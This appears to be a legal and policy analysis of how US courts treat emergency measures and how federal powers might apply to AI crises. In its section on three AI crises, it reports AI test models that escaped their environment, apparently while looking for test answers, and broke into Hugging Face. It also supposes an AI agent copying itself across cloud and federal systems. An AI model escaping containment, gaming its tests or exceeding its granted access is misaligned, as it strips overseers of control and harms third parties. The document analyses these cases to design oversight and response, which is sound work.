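1. The company files a complaint, normally in a federal district court, explaining how the measure injures it and why the measure is unlawful. Challenges to some measures, including workplace safety standards, go straight to an appeals court.
2. The company asks for a temporary restraining order or, for longer protection, a preliminary injunction, which usually takes a few weeks and lasts until the judge decides the whole case. The judge considers whether the company will probably win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, how an order would affect the government, and the public interest.
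3. The losing side appeals and asks for a stay, which suspends the ruling during the appeal. If the government gets one, its measure remains in force even though a judge has found it unlawful.
4. Either side can ask the Supreme Court to grant a stay or lift one. The request goes to the justice responsible for that part of the country, who can refer it to all nine. Lawyers call this the emergency docket, and the Court usually decides these requests on written arguments alone.
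5. The lower courts go on to decide the case, which the Supreme Court may then review in full.

The Supreme Court's emergency docket can move quickly. Landlords challenging the eviction ban applied on August 20, 2021, according to SCOTUSblog. The government had until noon on August 23 to answer, and the Court ruled on August 26. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*, the vaccine case, employers applied on December 17, 2021 and won 27 days later, after an unusual oral argument. The businesses that sued over the tariffs waited about ten months for a final ruling, even though the Court expedited the case.

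### Who benefits when a challenger wins

For years a single district judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. On June 27, 2025, in a case about President Trump's birthright citizenship order, the Supreme Court largely ended that practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025) explains that under the Judiciary Act of 1789, an injunction may reach no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. E&E News' *Supreme Court takes aim at nationwide injunctions* reports that Justice Barrett wrote for the Court that nothing like a universal injunction existed at the founding.

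The Court left open other routes to broad relief. Plaintiffs can sue as a class, and a state or trade association can sometimes sue on behalf of many people. A court can also set aside an agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which can remove it for everyone. Sohoni (2026, *Stanford Law Review*) finds the effect of *CASA* hard to estimate, partly because many judges were already narrowing universal injunctions. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with such injunctions in the roughly five months before the ruling (*Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*). According to a Legis1 summary of that study, 14 of those injunctions were still nationwide a year later and courts had issued 16 more.

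The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* warns that the legal status of setting aside a rule may become more precarious after *CASA*. Courts also can't use this remedy against the president, who is not an "agency" under the Act. Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2025) notes that courts can set aside agency actions taken under an executive order, not the order itself, and that challengers may need a new lawsuit if an agency takes new action under the order.

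*CASA* would matter little if the government ordered six large AI developers to stop training, because each could afford to sue. It would matter much more for a rule covering thousands of small developers or researchers, because one could win an injunction while the rest remained bound, unless they had joined a class or an association had sued for them. Companies fighting export controls would probably have to bring their own cases too, since the export statute exempts BIS from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

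### The eviction ban

In March 2020 Congress suspended evictions for 120 days from properties with federal support. When that law expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a wider ban, which the blog Jackscamp dates to September 4, 2020. It covered all residential property nationwide and carried criminal penalties. Congress extended it for one month, and the CDC then extended it three times on its own authority.

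The CDC relied on a 1944 public health law whose first sentence authorizes regulations necessary to prevent disease from spreading between states. The second sentence lists examples, such as inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and destroying contaminated animals, and ends with "other measures" that officials judge necessary. The government argued that the first sentence was broad enough to allow a ban on evictions, because tenants who lost their homes might spread COVID-19.

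The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The majority thought the examples showed that Congress had in mind measures aimed directly at the disease. An eviction ban affects the spread of infection between states only if some evicted tenants move to another state while infected. Even if the text had been ambiguous, the majority would have required clearer language for a measure protecting between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. It also objected that the government's reading had no obvious limit, and asked whether the CDC could order free grocery delivery to the sick.

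Justice Breyer, dissenting, answered that the same law allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. He added that Congress had extended the CDC's order, which is the dissent's strongest evidence that lawmakers accepted the agency's reading. But Congress extended it for only a month and did not act when it was about to lapse in July 2021.

The Supreme Court could have ended the CDC's eviction ban earlier. In June 2021, four justices voted to lift the stay that kept it in force. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he voted to leave the stay in place because the ban was due to end in a few weeks and states needed time to distribute rental aid. The ban expired on July 31, and the CDC reimposed a slightly narrower version three days later. Kavanaugh's June opinion then helped the landlords argue that they would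 win.

### Two vaccine rules on the same day

On November 5, 2021, the Biden administration issued two COVID-19 vaccine rules without first taking public comment. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked one and allowed the other.

The blocked rule came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards. It told employers with at least 100 employees to require workers either to be vaccinated or to wear masks and test weekly, and it covered about 84 million workers. OSHA issued it as an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect on publication. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the agency must show that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or harmful substances or agents or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them.

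Six justices held that the challengers would probably win. The majority reasoned that Congress had given OSHA power over dangers at work, while COVID-19 also spreads at home, in schools and at sporting events. OSHA had never issued such a broad health rule in its half century. The majority accepted that OSHA could regulate particular jobs with special risks, such as research on the virus. The three dissenters answered that the statute covers "new hazards" and does not limit them to dangers found only at work. This is a good argument from the text, but the majority would not accept it for a measure of this size.

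The second rule required most staff at health facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money to be vaccinated, with medical and religious exemptions, and affected about 10 million workers. The law lets the health secretary set conditions that he "finds necessary" for the health and safety of these facilities' patients. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the rule fell within that power. The Secretary had long regulated infection control and the qualifications of health workers, and vaccination requirements were common in health care.

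The Court also agreed that the department had good cause to skip public comment, even though the Secretary had taken two months to draft the rule. He had found that delay would endanger patients because the Delta variant was spreading and winter was approaching. The Court let him consult the states after the rule took effect. Justice Alito objected that vaccines had been widely available for ten months. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, he warned that the Court had set no limit on when an agency could "regulate first and listen later".

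Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities, so the distinction they drew decided both cases. The health department was protecting the patients its statute describes, in facilities it already supervised and paid, while OSHA was using its power over workplaces to address a danger that existed everywhere. The Court's use of history is harder to defend. It counted the novelty of OSHA's rule heavily against the agency, but excused the health department for going further than before because the department had never faced an infection problem on this scale, which was also true of OSHA.

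A condition on federal money is also less coercive in form than a direct order, although few hospitals could survive without Medicare. In an AI emergency, this precedent would help the health department defend safety conditions on hospitals' use of AI.

### From power plants to student loans

A Supreme Court majority first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* on June 30, 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency had interpreted its power to set pollution limits based on the "best system of emission reduction" as allowing it to push the electricity industry away from coal. Six justices held that such a consequential policy needed clear authorization from Congress. The case involved no emergency, but it established the test that challengers now apply to emergency measures.

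*Biden v. Nebraska*, decided on June 30, 2023, is a closer parallel to an AI crisis. A 2003 law lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in connection with a national emergency. During the pandemic, the Biden administration tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion in debt. The emergency was real and the president had declared it, and Congress had written the law for emergencies. The government argued that such laws are meant to give officials discretion when something unforeseen happens. The Supreme Court ruled against it six to three because the majority read "modify" as allowing only modest changes.

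*Loper Bright* (June 2024) ended the deference judges had given since 1984 to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, though judges may still give weight to an agency's expertise. The major questions doctrine goes further and puts the government at a disadvantage.

Agencies keep some discretion under *Loper Bright*. If Congress has expressly left a judgment to an official, the court mainly checks that the official stayed within the law's limits and reasoned sensibly. This helps the government under the Defense Production Act, but even broad discretion over how to use a power doesn't settle whether that power includes halting AI research.

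### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law. Some rates changed within days, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law does not authorize tariffs.

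IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, noted that these two words are 16 words apart and could not bear the weight the government put on them. His main reasons were:

- A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name any other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax.
- IEEPA lists nine actions, such as investigating, blocking and prohibiting, and none of them raises revenue.
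- The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would make part of the law unconstitutional.

The government argued that because a president may prohibit imports altogether, he should be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that tariffs differ in kind from the listed powers because they raise money for the Treasury.

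The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it, stressing that the tariffs involved trillions of dollars and that no president had used IEEPA this way in almost 50 years. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that Gorsuch sees the doctrine as a rule protecting Congress's power, while Barrett sees it as common sense about how people read a text in context.

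Roberts also rejected the argument that courts should read emergency statutes more broadly. He pointed out that the Court had already done so in *Nebraska*, that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, and that Congress could end one only with enough votes to override a veto. He reasoned that Congress would have used clear words to let a declaration trigger a power that is so hard to take back.

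Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, joined by Thomas and Alito, made a strong historical argument. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 percent surcharge on many imports, and in 1975 an appeals court upheld it under IEEPA's predecessor, which used the same wording. Congress kept that wording when it passed IEEPA two years later, and Kavanaugh inferred that lawmakers knew it covered tariffs. The majority replied that one limited opinion from a specialized court had not settled the meaning. Kavanaugh also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

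Only three justices joined the part of the Supreme Court's tariffs opinion that rejected an emergency exception, so Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) overstates its force by calling it a "holding" that challengers can use elsewhere. But in *Nebraska*, a majority had already rejected much the same argument for an exception.

The votes suggest that foreign and domestic AI measures would face different tests. In *Nebraska*, six justices applied the major questions doctrine to a domestic emergency program. In the tariff case, three of those six refused to apply it to a foreign affairs statute, and three other justices decided the case without it. An AI measure aimed at foreign transactions could therefore survive if the ordinary meaning of its statute covers it. A measure aimed at American companies' domestic work would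 probably need much clearer statutory language.

### How long the measures lasted

| Measure | Took effect | Supreme Court ruling | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction ban | September 4, 2020 | August 26, 2021 | 353 |
| Vaccine-or-test rule | November 5, 2021 | January 13, 2022 | 28 |
| Student debt cancellation | Never | June 30, 2023 | 0 |
| Drug-related tariffs on China | February 4, 2025 | February 20, 2026 | 381 |
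| Worldwide tariffs | April 5, 2025 | February 20, 2026 | 321 |

The figure for the eviction ban excludes the three-day gap in the summer of 2021, and the figure for the vaccine rule excludes the weeks when an appeals court had blocked it. OSHA had promised not to penalize employers before January 10, so it could enforce the rule for only three days. Courts stopped the debt plan before the government had cancelled any loans under it.

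The long-lived measures stayed in effect after losing in court because judges suspended the rulings during appeals. The eviction ban continued for most of the 113 days after a district judge in Washington found it unlawful, and the tariffs continued for 268 days after the trade court ruled against them. By then the government had collected an estimated $170 billion, according to Arnold & Porter. The Supreme Court's ruling did not address refunds. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump responded to the ruling by announcing new tariffs under a 1974 law that caps them at 15 percent and 150 days.

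An AI developer might get relief faster than importers did because it has a better claim to irreparable harm. The government can refund a tariff, but it can't give back a month lost in a race with competitors. The government could reply that nobody can recall dangerous model weights after their release, so wrongly blocking a two-week ban could do permanent damage, while wrongly upholding it would set the developer back two weeks.

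That argument best suits a short measure with a fixed end date, and Kavanaugh's first vote on the eviction ban shows that the date can matter. It is less reliable when the measure is plainly unauthorized. In the OSHA case, the government estimated that its rule would save more than 6,500 lives, but the majority declined to weigh those lives against the costs, which it considered a job for elected officials.

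### A pause on large training runs

Suppose a developer loses control of a model, and the Commerce Department orders every American company to stop training runs above 10^27 operations for 90 days. The department relies on the Defense Production Act, assuming the Act is still in force.

The government's best argument is the broad wording of the Defense Production Act's allocations power, which covers facilities such as data centers and lets the president decide the conditions. The government also used the Act to ration steel, copper and aluminum across American industry during the Korean War, so large economic effects under it are not new.

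The companies would answer that those controls dealt with shortages, which the pause would not. They would compare the pause to the eviction ban, since officials would again be reading broad words apart from the purpose Congress gave them. If the Act allowed this pause, it would be hard to say why it did not allow the president to close any industry he considered dangerous. They would also cite the bills in Congress that would let officials halt AI models as evidence that officials lack the power now. That evidence is fairly weak, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm existing powers.

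The companies would probably win. The pause restrains domestic research, so the six justices in the *Nebraska* majority would have reason to demand clear authorization. Even Mark and Scher (2025), who argue for government approval of advanced models in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the major questions doctrine will require new legislation. The pause might still last a few weeks before a judge blocked it, since the steel companies and Anthropic each took 22 days to win their first injunctions.

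### A ban on releasing model weights

Suppose instead that a developer plans to publish a model that tests show can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The president declares an emergency over foreign bioterrorism and uses IEEPA to forbid publication for 60 days.

The statutory case for restricting the posting of model weights is stronger than it was for tariffs, because IEEPA expressly lets a president "prohibit" exports, and posting weights where foreigners can download them looks much like exporting them. There is also precedent. After the old export control statute lapsed in 1994, presidents used IEEPA to keep export rules in force, and from 1996 those rules covered posting encryption code online.

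The developer would reply that IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, that no foreigner has one in the weights before publication, and that the ban also keeps the weights from Americans. It would rely mainly on the law's exemption for informational materials. A judge would probably consider that exemption before any constitutional claim, because courts try to avoid constitutional questions when a statute can settle the case.

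If the exemption didn't protect the weights, the developer would turn to the First Amendment. The main precedents come from the dispute over encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that machines run, and argue that the Bernstein court declined to protect it. But the judges left that question open, and the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

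The developer's best argument is that people use weights to communicate. Researchers share them so that others can check their findings and study how a model works. Users download them to write and read text, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda by mail. If publishing weights is speech, a ban on publication is a prior restraint, which judges presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

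The government's best precedent is a 2001 appeals court decision about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code did. The government would argue that an order against posting model weights also targets what they do, since the danger comes from running them.

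The DVD case is the closer comparison because it also involved software that people published for others to run. Under that approach, the government would have to show an important interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A 60-day ban on one model, supported by test results and with a prompt hearing before a judge, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. A ban on all open-weight models above a certain size would be much harder to justify, and so would a ban on papers describing how to train them.

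### A workplace AI safety standard

Suppose a faulty update causes AI-controlled warehouse robots to injure workers, and OSHA issues an emergency temporary standard requiring employers to keep people away from the robots, install a manual cutoff and test the software before restarting the robots.

This is legally the strongest of the three measures. The danger comes from the job, the robots are a "new hazard", and OSHA has regulated dangerous machinery for decades. The vaccine ruling supports the standard because the Court accepted rules aimed at risks specific to certain jobs. OSHA could make a similar argument for a laboratory where an AI agent controls equipment that handles dangerous viruses.

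Employers would argue that OSHA had not shown a grave danger, or that ordinary machine safety rules were enough. Those objections have often succeeded. OSHA issued nine emergency standards before the pandemic. Companies challenged six, and courts fully upheld only one of those. OSHA would need injury reports, evidence that other warehouses used the same software, and an explanation of why existing rules would not protect workers.

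The standard would be much more vulnerable in court if OSHA extended it to every office that uses a chatbot, because people face chatbots' risks outside work too. OSHA would have a similar problem if it told AI developers to stop training a model that might escape human control. Such a model would endanger the public as well as the developer's employees, and the Court held that OSHA has no general power to protect the public.

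Even a valid emergency standard is temporary. By law, OSHA is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months, but often takes years to write one. The standard would also protect only employees, so a developer could comply by moving its staff away from a dangerous system while continuing to run it.

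## Three AI crises worked through day by day

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, and the models were apparently looking for the test's answers. The early warnings in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes.

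| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue. |
| About July 9 | The models start to break out. |
| July 11–13 | They attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
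| July 18 or 19 | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 23 | A White House official says the president's technology adviser is monitoring the situation. |

OpenAI seems to have noticed its agent's attack only after someone had notified the FBI. Sources told Reuters this, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said its own security team discovered the activity, and both accounts could be true if the team did so after the FBI was notified. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

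No federal agency has announced using a legal power against OpenAI over the breach. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a briefing and some new bills. Members of Congress wrote letters, which OpenAI was not legally required to answer. Rep. Casar's office called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs. The Commerce Department could have demanded those logs under the Defense Production Act, which was in force all summer. States went further. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and California's opened an investigation.

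The government did have some informal influence. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking federal approval to release its most powerful model that month. No law required that approval.

### How officials would find out

Federal law does not require a developer to report an incident involving a model it uses only internally. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours.

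The definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define it identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's 24-hour duty depends on the same definition.

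A California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law. The deadlines might have made little difference in this case, because OpenAI went public two or three days after finding the escape, within New York's 72-hour limit. A duty to report the warnings in May and June would have helped officials more.

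California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, but the Legislature told it to weigh trade secrets and security risks first. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Otherwise, federal officials depend on the voluntary testing agreements, the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409, calls to the FBI and employees who speak up. The framework now centers on planned releases, and Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that it also applies when a company starts using a model internally.

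In the three imagined cases below, day 1 is the day federal officials learn of the problem. In each case, Congress is assumed to have kept the Defense Production Act in force after December 11, 2026.

### A foreign group steals a model's weights

The developer discovers the theft and calls the FBI. No state law requires the call, because nobody has been hurt yet.

| Day | What officials do | Who must obey |
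|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Commerce Department uses IEEPA to make up to nine cloud companies name the foreign customers renting large numbers of chips. | Those cloud companies |
| 7 | Investigators identify the thieves. The Treasury freezes their assets, and BIS puts them on the Entity List. | Anyone in the United States who deals with them, and exporters of American goods |
| 30 | The Treasury sanctions two foreign resellers that still rent the group chips. | Anyone in the United States who deals with the resellers |
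| 90 | The sanctions continue. The thieves, running the model on chips in a country that ignores them, publish the weights. | Nobody who already has a copy |

Sanctions are the strongest tool here, but the Treasury has to know whom to sanction, so the demand for customer records comes first. A 2016 trade secrets law also lets the developer ask a federal judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to order stolen material seized without warning the thief. That works only if a copy is within the court's reach.

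The November rule on remote access to chips would not stop the thieves from using overseas data centers. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, so they could run many copies without reaching the rule's threshold.

A court would almost certainly uphold the sanctions. Legal trouble would start on day 90 if officials told American websites to remove the published weights or forbade Americans to download them. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would give the websites a good argument, and the TikTok case suggests a judge might block the order within two months. By then the weights would be on thousands of computers anyway. Officials would do better to spend the first 90 days finding and patching the systems the model could attack.

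### An agent spreads through cloud servers and federal systems

Suppose an AI agent uses stolen passwords to copy itself onto servers at several American cloud companies and into the networks of a dozen federal agencies. At first nobody knows who built it.

CISA can issue an emergency directive on day 1 telling civilian agencies to revoke the passwords and keys the agent has used and then disconnect the affected machines. The Pentagon gives similar orders for its own networks. The directive does not bind the cloud companies, but most would probably act without an order because an intruder on their servers threatens their business. Hugging Face stopped the July attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

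By day 7 the Justice Department could have a warrant. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned email servers before telling the owners. The FBI could ask to delete the agent in the same way, if it can reliably tell the agent's files from legitimate software. Meanwhile, CISA could place a rated order for chips and for a model to help with the search. Hugging Face reported that the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered its defense, so it used open models instead. CISA might therefore need a version with fewer restrictions, but its authority to demand one from an unwilling developer is legally doubtful.

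On day 30 the agencies would be reporting that they had removed the agent, and some of those reports would be wrong, as some were after the 2025 Cisco directive. If the agent had reached hospitals, the health department could have an interim final rule in force by then. Officials would also be trying to find out who had rented the first servers, which would be easier if Commerce had finished its rule on identifying cloud customers.

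The cleanup would probably still be under way on day 90, as it was after SolarWinds. Removing copies from servers abroad would depend on foreign police and companies.

Few people would sue over the directive or the warrants. The difficult legal question arises if the agent relies on a model running on the developer's own computers. The developer could disable every copy of the agent at once by switching off the model, and in most cases it would. But if it refused because thousands of paying customers used the same model, no agency could simply order it to comply. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that keeping the model running broke a law, and the judge might reasonably ask why the developer could not block the agent's accounts instead.

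### A developer refuses to delay a release

An American company plans to offer a new model to the public on day 7 and publish its weights on day 30. Government testers conclude that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company's scientists think the model offers little beyond published papers. The company has no federal contracts, owns its data centers, and says it will not wait.

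| Day | What officials do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BIS sends an is-informed letter requiring a license before any foreign national can use the model. | It takes its foreign staff off the project and prepares to sue. |
| 7 | Commerce demands all the test results under the Defense Production Act. | It hands them over and opens the model to customers who prove they are US citizens or permanent residents. |
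| 30 | The president uses IEEPA to forbid publication of the weights for 60 days. | It asks a judge for a temporary restraining order. |
| 90 | The 60-day order expires unless the president renews it. | It publishes the weights. |

The letter would copy the government's action against Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter on June 12 requiring a license for any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, to access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted selected partners and the company's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. DW reports that Commerce lifted the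 controls by July 1, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included finding and fixing security risks.

That letter halted the models because they were already on the market and the company had hours to comply. A developer with a week's notice and an identity check can obey the same letter and still launch to more than 300 million people, including any American who wants to make a pathogen.

The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS also departed from its long-standing position that remote use of software is generally not an export. One of the letter's two grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which does little to explain a ban on Canadians. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, but the suit had little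 left to stop once the government lifted the controls.

BIS would have a better justification in a pathogen case, since its rules already cover help with biological weapons. The developer could still cite BIS's old position on remote access to argue that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers, and a judge could take that argument seriously. Even if the government won, the letter would not protect anyone from American users.

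None of the other tools fills that gap well. Officials have no shortage to justify an allocation order, and a procurement ban would not affect a company with no government business. A Federal Trade Commission case against the release would rest on an untested theory. California can fine developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, so the state might have a case if the company had promised not to release a model like this one. But the fine is at most $1 million, a minor expense for a leading developer.

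The 60-day ban on publishing weights is more likely to succeed than anything else in the table, but it could still fail if the judge decided that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers the weights. The judge's first decision, perhaps within two days, would matter most, because if it let the developer publish while the case continued, a later government win would come too late to stop the release.

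The government's strongest remaining leverage is the company's fear of what officials might do next, such as holding up export licenses. That may be enough to sway a company that needs its regulators' goodwill, but officials cannot count on it, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

### Proposals for new powers

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would work like this:

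1. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the developer to take proportionate action, up to shutting the model down. The developer must also preserve the weights and records and notify users.
3. The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
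4. The developer can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days. Violations cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill would help most with the spreading agent, because a loss of control counts as a covered incident. It would not help with the pathogen model before release, because no incident would have occurred yet. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill is unclear on this.

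Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a broader power. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can improve its successors, and the pace of frontier development. He suggested that the government be able to block training or releases and that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

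A power to block releases would resolve the pathogen case on day 1. A power to block training would also cover a model that its developer never sells, which no current tool reliably reaches. Developers disagree about how much authority to grant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails testing, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress includes emergency halting orders, which makes it closer to Anthropic's plan.

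### Preparing under existing law

Agencies can prepare without waiting for Congress. BIS could keep a template letter for a dangerous model, and Commerce could keep its questions for cloud companies ready to send. Justice Department lawyers could draft a request for a restraining order, leaving blanks for the evidence, and arrange for testers to brief a judge on classified results. An exercise would show whether anyone at CISA knows whom to call overnight at each cloud company, and which official decides when Commerce and the White House disagree.

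An agency that drafts a rule in advance takes a legal risk, because a judge may ask why it did not use the time to take public comments. The agency can avoid this problem by taking comments early on a rule that takes effect only when a defined emergency occurs. Companies could then point out mistakes before the rule could hurt them.

Preparation would save days in the first two cases, but in the pathogen case it would mostly get officials to court sooner, still relying on the same weak statutes.

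### The risk of abuse and capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Some on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. That is less true now, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Agreement among the three leading companies does not ease the worry about capture.

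The capture argument is stronger against audits and risk assessments than against a power to halt one dangerous model. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionately more, so they can protect incumbents. A power to halt a model mainly affects the companies that build the most capable models. The Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold protects small rivals, but it also exempts small developers that are reckless.

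The more serious objection is that officials could abuse such a power. In the case Judge Lin decided for Anthropic and in the renewed coal plant orders, officials recently stretched powers they already had. An official with lawful power to shut down a model could threaten a critic with a shutdown without ever signing an order.

Supporters can answer that officials already improvise, with fewer safeguards. The June letter to Anthropic came without a hearing, published evidence or an end date. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now consider his ad hoc measures worse than anything President Biden proposed. A statute could require written evidence, a quick hearing and a statement of what would end the order.

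That reply holds only if Congress writes those limits into the law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* itself warns against overly broad regulatory power. The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a shutdown order and no deadline for the court to rule. If an order expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it, officials would have time to contain a dangerous model, and a company shut down only for displeasing the White House could reopen within two weeks.
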